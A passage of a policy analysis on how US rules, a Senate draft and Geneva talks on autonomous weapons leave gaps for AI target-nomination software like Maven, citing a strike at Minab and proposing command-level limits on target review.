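Most of these rules would not apply to software like Maven when a person approves each target. The Pentagon's directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers a missile's own software that detects vehicles and ranks them for an operator, because that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It probably does not cover the same software when a headquarters uses it to build a target list. This distinction has little to do with the risk to civilians, since one list can lead to hundreds of strikes.

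The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon would close the gap for a headquarters system that ran the whole process by itself, but not for software that only nominated targets, even if the person approving them was rushed. Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions rather than overhauling them, because people routinely confuse the categories of weapon.

Some American rules are broader. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI system. The June memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI across national security. Neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum age for the image used to identify it. The Senate draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so its requirement to record the reasons for selecting a target could apply to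 some decision-support systems, depending on the definitions in the final law. Gallego asked specifically about targeting recommendations from such systems.

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and the experts' report does not regulate software that leaves a person to select every target. Even a strict treaty based on the report would have had no effect on the strike in Minab, where people approved the target. The existing duty to verify targets applied there, but it does not specify how recent the intelligence must be or how long anyone must spend checking it.

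Armed forces could set limits of this kind without waiting for a treaty. A command could refuse to approve any building as a target without a recent image and a search of public maps, and cap nominations at the number its staff can check. These limits would constrain a target list much as limits on area and time constrain an autonomous weapon. They would also have given the officers at Minab a chance to notice the school.
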